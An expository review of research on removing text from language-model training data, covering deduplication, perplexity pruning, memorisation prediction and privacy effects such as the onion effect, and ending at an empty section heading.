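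C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages, has about 360 million documents, so checking every pair for duplicates would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used two faster methods, one for exact repeats and one for near copies.

To find exact repeats, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the strings that run from each letter to the end are, in alphabetical order, "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two entries that begin with it are next to each other. Any repeated passage produces neighbouring entries in the same way, so one pass through the list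 finds every repeat. When two documents shared a stretch of at least 50 tokens, the researchers deleted it from one of them and kept the rest of that document.

This method misses copies with small changes, such as web pages that fill in one template with different cities and dates. For these, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which treats a document as the set of all its runs of five consecutive tokens. The Jaccard index of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. A hash function turns each run into an apparently random number, and the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. The method compares 9,000 such numbers in 450 groups of 20, and a pair is a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For a Jaccard index of s, the probability of this is

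1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability of a match rises from 1.6% at an index of 0.6 to 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. Lee and colleagues then removed a document only if editing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn it into its match.

Suppose two 100-token notices differ in two tokens, some distance apart. Each change affects five of a notice's 96 runs, so the notices share 86 of the 106 distinct runs between them, and MinHash finds the pair 99.9% of the time. If they differ in four tokens, they share 76 of 116 runs, and MinHash finds the pair only 9% of the time, although 96% of their tokens are the same. If the four changes are evenly spaced, no identical stretch reaches 50 tokens, so a collection cleaned with both methods would probably still contain both notices.

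C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but about 3% of its documents were still near copies, and about 7% of its tokens belonged to exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the corresponding figures were about 14% and 19%, partly because many sites carry the same story.

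### How much less the models repeated

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt. The table gives the share of tokens in this output that belonged to a 50-token stretch copied exactly from the training data.

| Training text | After one pass | After two passes |
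|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near copies removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass, the deduplicated models copied 10 to 14 times less than the original model. After two passes, they copied only 6 to 9 times less, perhaps because the second pass repeated every passage that deduplication had left in the data.

Deduplication hardly reduced accuracy. On ordinary C4 validation text, all the models had similar perplexity. The deduplicated models did worse on validation passages that had near copies in the original training data, but the original model had an unfair advantage there because it had trained on those copies. On Wikipedia text, removing exact repeats lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, even though the model trained on fewer tokens. Smaller models trained from different random starting points varied by about 1 point,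 so the improvement is probably real.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Over this range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so reducing ten copies to five would prevent about seven eighths of the repetition. Doubling the number of passes through the data raised the rate only about threefold. The effect may be smaller because extra passes, unlike extra copies, don't make one sequence more common relative to the others.

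To test deduplication directly, Kandpal and colleagues used two of Lee and colleagues' models, one trained on the original data and one trained on data without exact repeats. From a million generated samples, they recovered 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences of training text from the first model and 68,090 from the second, about 21 times fewer. The count can exceed the number of samples because a long copied passage contains many overlapping sequences. This shows that the improvement doesn't depend on one way of counting, but it doesn't replicate the earlier result, because the models are the same.

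Deduplication protected less against membership inference. The AUCs of two simple attacks fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68, but the AUC of a third, which compares the model's perplexity with a reference model's, only fell from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages a deduplicated model still repeats are unusual, which would make them easier to recognise as training text.

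### What survives, and what it costs

Deduplication was common by 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model with 20 billion parameters, notes that every larger model known at the time, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, either used some form of deduplication or had too few published details to tell. Models trained on deduplicated text still reproduce some of it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same three C4 models and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation. It suggests that some repetition remains in the data because a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes can't catch every copy, and because "copy" has several reasonable definitions.

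Ghosh and colleagues studied 10,000 strings that a version of Pythia still memorised after training on deduplicated text. Typical examples were licence notices, lines of code that count upwards, and a well-known Bible passage. OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different collection, reproduced 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did as well as Pythia or better on 39%. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context and that Pythia didn't really memorise them. This is convincing for the counting code, but less so for the Bible passage, because both collections surely contain the Bible. Ghosh and colleagues also write that the strings contain no private information, though one of their examples is a licence header with a developer's email address.

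OLMo's accuracy on these leftovers suggests that adding a perplexity filter after deduplication would leave many of them in.

Some evidence suggests that deduplication can reduce accuracy. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which models with 146 million parameters were trained for many passes over 100 million tokens of C4. Models trained on a further deduplicated version had a higher loss on ordinary C4 validation text. That text still contained the usual amount of boilerplate, so models that had seen less boilerplate were at a disadvantage. Whether this is a real drawback depends on whether the model needs to predict boilerplate well. The experiment is also far from normal pretraining, because the best number of passes was 59.

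A more practical worry is that deduplication could remove text that is repeated for a good reason. Lee and colleagues point out that a credit to an author often appears in identical words in many documents, so deleting the shared stretch could leave the quoted content without its credit. They also note that answering factual questions without looking anything up requires memorisation, and they didn't test whether deduplication harms this ability. However, an earlier study found that models could get considerably worse when heavily repeated text made up more than 3% of the training data.

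### Planting a known number of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in pretraining data, including book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, as Meeus and colleagues had done with copyright traps. Each text went into the data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained matching models without the planted texts.

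The surrounding data came from DCLM, an open collection of filtered web pages. Its makers had deduplicated it with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which pieces of text have already appeared. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 documents that matched a planted text, to keep the copy counts accurate.

Memorisation grew with the number of copies, but more slowly in the larger collection. A text with 16 copies among 500 billion tokens was memorised less than the same text with 16 copies among 100 billion. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. The finished 1-billion-parameter model hadn't memorised the planted texts if they appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

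The number of harmless copies depends on the test. For recent Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss after four copies, but word-for-word repetition began to rise only at 16. For some test questions, a single copy improved the model's answers. Reducing a passage to one copy should therefore prevent most word-for-word repetition at this scale, but it would not remove every effect of the passage.

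Deduplication also can't remove information that appears in different words each time. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. Given only a person's name, the larger model was better at supplying a detail after training on many paraphrases than after training on exact copies. This isn't verbatim memorisation by the definition used here, but it may matter just as much to the person described.

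### Keeping the bottom, middle or top

Marion and colleagues divided 7.6 billion tokens of web text into passages of 2,048 tokens and ranked them by perplexity under a reference model. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the passages, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new model on each selection. At 50%, keeping the bottom removes the least predictable half of the text, keeping the top removes the most predictable half, and keeping the middle removes a quarter from each end.

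Keeping only the bottom of the ranking, which is the most predictable text, tests the proposal to delete unpredictable text. It gave the worst results, and they got worse as the reference model got larger. Poor rankings are unlikely to be the cause, since larger reference models gave better results when the middle or top was kept. Training on predictable text alone did more harm when the ranking identified that text more reliably.

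The best version used a reference model with 52 billion parameters to rank the text by perplexity and kept the middle half. A new 124-million-parameter model trained on that half had a perplexity 0.97% lower than one trained on all the text. Keeping only the middle 30% lowered perplexity by 0.80%. Pruning needs a good ranking to work. The best result with a 124-million-parameter reference model was about 2% worse than the best with the larger one, which would put it slightly behind training on all the text.

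The best pruned model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 1.5% over the model trained on everything. But some models of this size trained on a random selection also beat that model, so not all of the gain came from choosing the right passages. The middle selection still beat random selection at every training set size.

The best-performing version deleted both the most surprising quarter of the text and the most predictable quarter, and either deletion may have helped more than the other. Among the versions that deleted only surprising text, the smallest cut was 30%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from deleting just the most surprising 2% or 5%, where garbled pages are probably most common.

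Marion and colleagues also ranked passages by memorisation. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Deleting the best-reproduced passages worked better than the other ways of using this score, and the best result came from deleting 30% of all passages. But this method never beat training on everything, and it did about as well as random deletion. This suggests that memorised text is worth about as much to the model as any other text, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove it for privacy reasons.

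The GLUE tests add little because, of the perplexity selections, they covered only the middle one, and the models were weak. On two of the six tasks, each with two possible answers, the model trained on all the data scored 50% and 52%, no better than guessing.

Marion and colleagues didn't report how much text the pruned models repeated, and pruning could have increased it. They trained every 124-million-parameter model for the same number of steps, equal to about 4.4 passes through the full dataset, so a model trained on half the text saw each passage about 8.8 times. If the threefold increase that Kandpal and colleagues found for a doubling of passes applies here, the model would repeat the surviving passages about three times as often. Total repetition would then rise unless the deleted passages had accounted for at least about two thirds of it. That seems unlikely when pruning keeps the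 lowest-perplexity text, which includes the boilerplate that models reproduce most readily. It is more likely when pruning keeps the middle of the perplexity range, because that deletes predictable text too.

### When the collection changes the answer

In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) pruned two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile mixes 22 sources, including legal text, code and scientific papers, and only 16% of it comes from general web pages, compared with 81% of Dolma. A reference model with 125 million parameters scored how predictable the text was, and the final models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. Of the selections Ankner and colleagues tried, keeping the least predictable half worked best for the Pile, and keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma.

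The table shows average scores on 33 question-answering tasks, adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Collection | Model size | All text | Best pruned half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 1 billion | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Pile | 3 billion | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma | 1 billion | 13.84 | 15.35 |
| Dolma | 3 billion | 19.20 | 19.79 |

On the Pile, deleting the most predictable text thus worked best. This probably has more to do with subject matter than with noise. Code and scientific papers tend to have low perplexity, and the pruning cut the shares of GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed Central to a third or less, while the shares of two web collections nearly doubled. The 3-billion-parameter model's score for world knowledge rose from 21.82 to 25.80, but its score for symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91.

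The perplexity results differed from the task results. On held-out text from the same collection, pruning raised the 1-billion-parameter models' perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51 for the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 for Dolma. Ankner and colleagues argue that perplexity is misleading here, because pruning deliberately changes the mixture of text that the model learns, while the held-out text keeps the old mixture. This also applies to Marion and colleagues' experiment, where keeping the lowest-perplexity examples may look worse on perplexity than it would on tasks, although nothing in Ankner and colleagues' results suggests that it would perform best.

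The benefit of pruning depends on having plenty of text. Pruning no longer helped when training required more than two passes over the original collection, because the pruned half then needed more than four. On Dolma, the gain also fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points when the 1-billion-parameter model trained for five times as long.

### An experiment that measured memorisation too

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to testing the proposal on both outcomes. Along with test loss, they measured contextual memorisation, their stricter alternative to counterfactual memorisation. The score for a string s after a given number of passes is

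mem(s) = (lowest loss on s without training on s − current loss on s) / (lowest loss on s without training on s)

and it is 0 until the current loss falls below the lowest loss. If a model that never trains on s reaches a loss of 0.8 at best, and a model that does train on s reaches 0.6, the score is 0.25. For most strings, they estimated the lowest loss from a test string that is about as common in the language, instead of retraining.

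They mainly used artificial languages, which let them control exactly how common each string is. A grammar starts from one symbol and keeps replacing symbols according to rules with fixed probabilities, until only digits or letters remain. In the language they used for the pruning test, each symbol has two possible replacements, with probabilities of 95% and 5%. For instance, one symbol becomes "312" 95% of the time and "123" 5% of the time. A finished string has 72 digits and takes 36 such choices. The string produced by the likely choice every time makes up about 16% of the language, since 0.95³⁶ is about 0.158. Each string with one unlikely choice makes up about 0.8%, and a string with five will hardly ever occur twice.

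Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on ten languages, training them on 16 to 1,024 strings for 50 passes. When a model predicted new strings best, it had already memorised some of its training strings. It had memorised nearly all of them in a language where all strings are about equally rare, and a sizeable share in a language with a few common strings. This agrees with Feldman's theory that the best possible learner can't avoid fitting rare examples, but observing it in these models doesn't prove the theory.

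For the pruning test, they trained Mistral-7B on the full set of strings, ranked the strings by the loss of this model at its best point, and kept the bottom, middle or top 33%. They then trained a new model on each selection and averaged the results over three runs. They compared all three selections with their own method, memorisation-aware training, which works as follows:

1. After each pass, find the share of test strings on which the model has got worse.
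2. Leave the same share of training strings out of the next pass, choosing those with the lowest loss.
3. Put a string back if the model begins to forget it.

This method gave a lower average test loss, less variation between test strings and less contextual memorisation than any of the three Marion-style selections. A version that saw the same data but removed only half as many strings per pass did worse on memorisation. In another language, its average score was 0.081, compared with 0.054 for the normal version. Ghosh and colleagues also found their method more effective than deduplication, which makes all strings equally common but doesn't stop the model from memorising the easier ones first.

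The result counts against the proposal in one respect, because the method that reduced memorisation most left out the strings the model already predicted well and kept training on the difficult ones. But Ghosh and colleagues discuss the three selections only in comparison with their own method, memorisation-aware training. Its advantage over them doesn't establish whether keeping the bottom third leads to more or less memorisation than training on everything.

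These results may not hold for ordinary text. The artificial language contains no noise, because every string follows the grammar, so the most surprising third consists entirely of valid but unusual strings. Web text also includes garbled pages, and deleting those should do less harm. The reference model had trained on the strings it ranked, so its ranking partly reflects memorisation. Training made fifty passes over at most 1,024 strings, which resembles fine-tuning more than pretraining. Contextual memorisation is measured by lower loss, so a model can score highly without being able to reproduce any string verbatim.

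Ghosh and colleagues tested their own method on natural text by pretraining a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, in a single pass, on Shakespeare and on web text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. The loss varied less between test passages in every case. The average loss was lower for Shakespeare but slightly higher for all the web text. They didn't include the Marion-style selections in these tests, and they reported results for test loss, not memorisation.

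### Who loses when surprising text goes

A perplexity filter can delete good text just because it is unusual. Some builders of large text datasets have used models trained on Wikipedia to filter out high-perplexity text as unnatural. Suppose a passage of standard English has a perplexity of 15, and every third token is ten times less probable in a dialect version with the same content. The dialect version then has a perplexity of about 32, which is 15 times the cube root of 10.

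There is little direct evidence about how much removing unpredictable text harms speakers of dialects and minority languages. Neither Marion and colleagues nor Ankner and colleagues tested such text separately. Zhang and colleagues found that foreign-language documents were among the hardest to predict in their mostly English collections, so a filter would delete them among the first. Marion and colleagues cite a finding that lists of banned words disproportionately remove text by and about minorities, but a word list works very differently from a perplexity score. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that common cleaning methods tend to favour English speakers who publish in established places.

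The evidence on rare facts is also indirect. Ankner and colleagues trained a model on the less predictable half of the Pile, and it did better on world-knowledge questions. But its training data also contained more web pages and less code, so we can't attribute the gain to unpredictability itself. A perplexity filter has no safeguard like the one in loss-based fact selection, which is designed to keep rare facts that the model can learn.

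Removing even a small share of the training data could delete much of a small group's text. Suppose 1% of a collection is in a dialect, and 60% of that text is among the most surprising 5% of the collection. Deleting that 5% removes 60% of the dialect text but only 4.4% of everything else. The dialect's share of the training data drops from 1% to about 0.4%.

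## Removing text and training again

The studies of perplexity pruning in pretraining didn't report how much training text the new models repeated. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar and colleagues removed text, fine-tuned a model on the rest, and measured repetition and accuracy. Repetition fell sharply and accuracy hardly changed. But most of the text they removed was predictable, so the result supports something close to the opposite of removing unpredictable examples.

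### Predicting what a model will memorise

The study used web text (FineWeb), books (PG-19), mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath), code (The Stack), conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat) and emails (Enron). For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned small pretrained models in a single pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens, then ran the usual 50-token test. The share of sequences that Pythia 1.4B memorised ranged from 0.015% for web text to 4.6% for emails.

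To predict which sequences a model would memorise, they measured six features of each sequence before any fine-tuning:

- how far zlib can compress it
- its perplexity under the pretrained model
- how much the loss varies from token to token
- the size of the gradient, which reflects how strongly the sequence would change the model's parameters
- how much the loss on the sequence falls after one training step on that sequence alone
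- the same fall as a share of the starting loss

The fall in loss after one step is

ΔL(x) = L(θ; x) − L(θ − η∇L(θ; x); x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, here 0.00002. For such a small step, the fall is roughly η times the square of the gradient's size. A gradient of size 10 gives a fall of about 0.002, and one of size 30 gives about 0.018. The gradient's size and the absolute fall therefore carry much the same information, and both measure how quickly the model would learn the sequence.

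A classifier made of many small decision trees then learned from one finished fine-tuning run which feature values go with memorisation. For Pythia, its AUC for distinguishing memorised sequences from others ranged from 0.900 on chat to 0.999 on books. A classifier for a large model can be trained on labels from a small one, although the predictions get worse. When trained on what the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 memorised, a classifier predicted what the 14-billion-parameter version memorised with an AUC of 0.965 on web text, 0.909 on code and 0.734 on chat.

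### Removing the flagged text

Borkar and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning sequences by predicted risk, removed the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again from its pretrained state. They also tried removing a random 10%. The table gives the percentage of sequences memorised.

| Dataset | Full data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
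| Code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Chat | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 3.55 | 2.90 |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Web text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these figures come from single runs, but the result for code held across three runs, in which memorisation averaged 3.71% with the full data and 1.86% after removing the top 10%. Removing text at random made little difference, so training on less data doesn't explain the fall.

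Removing the top 10% raised perplexity on new text from the same domain by at most 1.6%. The largest rise was for chat, from 6.17 to 6.27. Scores on the five benchmarks moved by at most 1.7 percentage points, some up and some down. The benchmarks are a weak test, because they mostly measure what the model learned in pretraining, and one pass over a million short sequences adds little to that. The perplexity figures are more informative, but the study gives none for random removal, so it isn't clear whether removing flagged text raised perplexity more or less than removing the same amount of randomly chosen text would have.

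### Nearly the reverse of editing

On average, the memorised sequences compressed better than the others, had lower perplexity and a more even loss, and were quicker to learn. Examples include cookie notices, the Project Gutenberg licence, Bible verses and automatically generated code. A model learns little from text it already predicts well, so the small drop in accuracy is unsurprising.

Ranking sequences from lowest to highest perplexity identified memorised sequences nearly as well as the classifier on some datasets. For Qwen on web text, the 1% of sequences with the lowest perplexity contained 87.3% of all memorised sequences, compared with 99.2% for the classifier's top 1%. Deleting the half of the web text with the highest perplexity could therefore have removed at most 12.7% of the memorised sequences. Perplexity was much less useful for chat, where the lowest 1% contained only 7.7%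 of the memorised sequences.

Some memorised text was hard for the pretrained model to predict. One passage in the mathematics data, an advertisement for a service that prepares people for the GMAT business-school test, had a loss of 4.3 under Pythia (a perplexity of about 74). But the fine-tuning data repeated much of its wording. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with others that had a similar starting loss and learned about as fast, and counted how often their eight-token runs occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among mathematics sequences that Pythia learned quickly, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. The main exception was Pythia on Enron, where emails share so many headers and disclaimers that the researchers had to count 32-token runs to see the difference.

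The advertisement shows why the choice of reference model matters. A perplexity filter based on the pretrained model would probably delete it as surprising text. Wilson's editing would keep it, because similar passages in the fine-tuning data continue the same way.

Deduplication might have achieved much of the same reduction, particularly for chat. When the researchers left duplicates in the data, the number of copies and the compressed size together predicted Pythia's memorisation of chat with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for the features based on loss. But they didn't test this by fine-tuning a model on deduplicated data. The classifier may also remove every copy of a licence notice, because it gives them all similar scores, whereas deduplication keeps one.

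A classifier that looks for predictable text may miss a secret inside an ordinary message. A hidden account number makes the loss less even, which usually counts as a sign of safety. But a model can memorise such codes during fine-tuning when nothing else in the input reveals them. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that four appearances of each code were enough for median exposure to reach its maximum in a Qwen model that reads images. The removal test left out the Enron emails, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle private details of this sort.

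### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Borkar and colleagues don't say whether the removed sequences still count in the memorisation rate. Suppose a model memorises 40 of 1,000 sequences, and someone removes 100 sequences, including 20 of the 40, and trains a new model on the rest. If only the remaining 900 count, the rate falls from 4% to 2.2%, even if the new model memorises the same 20 remaining sequences as the old one.

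If the new model couldn't recite the 20 removed sequences, that would still be an improvement. But it might still recite them, because near copies may remain in the data and models can complete some texts they never saw verbatim, a finding that *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicates. Also testing the new model on the removed sequences would check for this.

When a tenth of the sequences were removed at random, the memorisation rate fell by 1% to 2% for mathematics and code and by about 7% for chat and books, and rose slightly for web text. This suggests that the rate was calculated over only the remaining sequences. If it had been calculated over the original million, it would have fallen by about a tenth, unless the model could still recite the removed text.

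If removing text does not affect whether the rest is memorised, the classifier's performance on a separate sample can be used to roughly estimate the new memorisation rate. For chat, the top 10% contained 37.1% of the memorised sequences, so removing it should lower the rate from 4.87% to about 3.4%. The measured rate was 2.90%, so there is no sign that other conversations were memorised in place of the removed ones. For code, the top 10% contained 86% of the memorised sequences, so the rate should fall from 3.72% to about 0.6%, but it fell only to 1.87%.

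One possible explanation is that the model began to memorise other code. Another, which seems to be at least part of the answer, is that the two measurements cover different sets of sequences. In the separate sample, 17.2% of the top 10% were memorised, which implies an overall rate of 2.0%, not 3.72%. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the fall for code is arithmetic, or whether removal led the model to memorise other code.

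The same method would leave more memorised text in a larger model. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 14B on code, the classifier's top 10% contained 57.7% of the memorised sequences, and 46.6% of that top 10% were memorised. These figures imply that the model memorised about 8.1% of all sequences, and that removing the top 10% would leave about 3.4% of all sequences memorised. That is more than the 2.0% that the 1.5-billion-parameter model memorised before any removal.

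### The images left behind

Removing some examples can make others more exposed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, showed this for image classifiers and membership inference. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attack works as follows:

1. Train many models on random halves of the photographs.
2. For each photograph, measure how decisively the models trained with it classify it, and do the same for the models trained without it.
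3. Fit one bell curve to each set of measurements.
4. Measure how decisively the target model classifies the photograph, and see which curve makes that value more likely.

Carlini and colleagues repeated this across 200,000 models to measure how reliably the attack worked on each photograph. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs, trained new models on the other 45,000 and ran the attack again. The new models were at most two percentage points less accurate.

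The attack was set to mistake only one in 10,000 photographs from outside the training set for training photographs. Before the removal, it correctly identified 1.5% of all the training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would later remain. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000. The figure would have stayed at 0.1% if the removal had not affected them.

With every photograph in the training set, these rates correspond to about 750 identifications before the removal and 270 after it, a fall of nearly two thirds. But only about 45 of the original 750 were among the photographs that remained, so the risk for the remaining photographs rose sixfold. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of outliers exposes another.

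They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noise.** Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs.
- **A smaller training set.** Removing 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Freed capacity.** The models might have used the space left by the removed outliers to memorise others. To test this, the researchers added 5,000 photographs from another collection with random labels, which should have filled the space. The remaining photographs were still exposed.
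- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate photographs.

Removing the outliers gradually didn't help either. Fifty rounds of 100 removals, with new scores after each round, gave almost the same result as removing them all at once, and more than 80% of the removed photographs were the same.

The researchers' explanation is that similar outliers make one another somewhat harder to identify. They picked ten photographs that had become much easier to identify after the full removal. For each one, removing only the 25 photographs that most influenced its exposure produced more than half of the increase. The same procedure had a much smaller effect on ten random photographs.

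Counterfactual memorisation measures how much better a model does on an example when that example is in its training data, so deleting one example can increase the memorisation of similar ones that remain. Suppose a clinic has records of two small terriers, and each helps a model predict the other. After one is deleted, a model trained without the remaining record does worse on it, while a model trained with it can still get it right. The gap between the two models grows, which strengthens the evidence that the record was in the training data. Any filter that deletes examples with low held-out predictability can have this effect on the similar examples it leaves in.

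### Email addresses in a language model

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in text. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on these articles. To test for extractable memorisation, they gave the model 25,000 ten-token prompts from ordinary web pages and searched its output for addresses from the training data.

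The researchers deleted every address that the model had produced, fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again and reused the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first one hadn't. They repeated the process, and no more addresses appeared after the fourth round of removal and retraining.

The remaining addresses may still have been extractable, because the test used greedy decoding. In a separate comparison, the researchers extracted up to 800 times as many addresses by sampling each token from the 40 most probable ones. Other prompts might also have produced more.

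The evidence for the onion effect is weaker here than for the photographs. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas removing random photographs had made almost no difference. The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity under the first fine-tuned model, close to that of the addresses it had produced. They were probably near the threshold for extraction, so a small change in training could have made them extractable.

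The researchers tried to rule out chance by fine-tuning five models again on unchanged data. The models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than these five did. But the five models kept the same data order, while removing addresses also shifts the text around them, because training joins all the articles and cuts them into 128-token blocks. A comparison with models trained on the same data in a different order would have been more convincing.

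Adding addresses had a clearer effect. The researchers trained ten models on increasing shares of the addresses, with each set including all the smaller ones. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Addresses already in the data also became more exposed. In 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models, the one trained on more addresses revealed more of those that both had trained on. This may be partly because a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, whatever the prompt.

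Some addresses became extractable only a while after the model had trained on them. In the researchers' experiments, up to a third of memorisation was delayed in this way. They suspected that later text with similar names was the cause, so that training on one John's address might make another John's extractable. To test this, they took 177 delayed cases, removed the later text that contained names from the addresses, and repeated that stretch of training. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable.

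This overstates the effect of the matching names, because many of these addresses might not have appeared with different training text anyway. In a smaller test, the researchers tried four addresses seven times each, replacing the later text with fresh text from the same dataset without filtering out names. The addresses became extractable in 36% of the trials, so fresh text alone prevented about 64% of the cases, compared with 94% for removing the matching names. The difference suggests that the names matter, but four addresses are too few for a good estimate of how much.

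### Fewer repetitions but different people

Similar text elsewhere in the training data, like exact copies, makes a passage easier for a model to recite but can make it harder to identify as training data. Removing predictable, repeated text should therefore reduce recitation, while removing outliers may make other outliers easier to identify through membership inference.

This would explain why total repetition fell so far in the fine-tuning experiments, and why few replacements appeared when researchers deleted everything a distilled model had memorised. It doesn't fully explain the email results, because those addresses were unique and removing some still exposed others to extraction. But the email totals are compatible with a large overall reduction. No address appeared after the last round, although some that were safe at first had been exposed before then.

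The people concerned may care less about the total than about whose data it includes. An audit may find that someone's address can't be extracted from one model, but the address can become extractable after other people's data is deleted and the model is retrained. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Anyone who removes text for privacy reasons therefore needs to test the retrained model on all the remaining text, not just on the examples extracted from the old model. Later training can also change the result, and *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that low recovery of private information doesn't mean that the information is gone.

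### Privacy risks that removal cannot reach

Even a perfect filter would address only a small part of the privacy problem, according to Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*. They describe five ways in which language model systems expose personal data:

- The model recites its training data.
- The provider leaks or shares users' conversations.
- An agent, a model that can use other software, passes on private documents.
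- The model infers something private, such as a location from a photograph.
- The model collects scattered public details about one person.

In an example of the last type, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Websites often use such details in security questions. Because the tool found the name by searching the web, removing it from the training data wouldn't have helped.

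Mireshghallah and Li also think that researchers have their priorities wrong. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 48% dealt with training data leaks, 44% with protecting conversations from direct exposure, and less than 8% with the other three types of incident. These shares alone don't prove that the priorities are wrong, because they don't measure how much harm each type causes or how easily research could prevent it. But the paper also lists large leaks that had nothing to do with memorisation. In one, more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable after users shared them using a button.

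Their case against worrying about verbatim repetition is strongest for pretraining, where they call the risk overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. This fits the planted-text experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which word-for-word repetition of Wikipedia passages began to rise only at 16 copies. The argument is less reassuring for passages from popular books, which may appear on many websites.

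The main reply is that fine-tuning is different, and Mireshghallah and Li agree. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, are often repeated several times during training, and commonly include text from users. By September 2025, they report, all the major providers were training on consumers' conversations unless users opted out. The removal method also worked least well on conversations. After Borkar and colleagues removed a tenth of the chat data, the model still memorised 2.90% of the sequences, or about 26,000 if that percentage covers only the 900,000 that remained.

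## How trained weights differ from a memory of stored examples

Removing examples and retraining a network can expose other examples, and it is hard to predict which. In a nearest-neighbour memory, deletion requires no retraining, and its effects can be calculated exactly. If the clinic deletes the record of the 23 kg dog mislabelled as a cat, a classifier with k = 1 changes its answer only for animals between 21.5 and 25 kg. It can never return the deleted record again, but if a second copy is on file, the wrong answers continue.

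A network has no record to delete. Each training step on a passage x changes parameters that every prediction uses. For a small step of size η, the loss on some other passage y changes by about

−η · ∇L(θ; x) · ∇L(θ; y)

where the two gradients are multiplied number by number and the results added up. Take a toy network with two parameters and a step size of 0.01. If the gradient is (3, 1) for an email from Dana and (2, 2) for one from her colleague, the product is 8, so training on Dana's email lowers the loss on her colleague's by about 0.08. A recipe with a gradient of (−1, 2) has a product of −1 with Dana's email, so its loss rises by 0.01. In a real network most of these effects are tiny, but few are exactly zero, and every later step starts from the changed parameters. Leaving out one email therefore changes the whole model slightly.

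### Text that returns after removal

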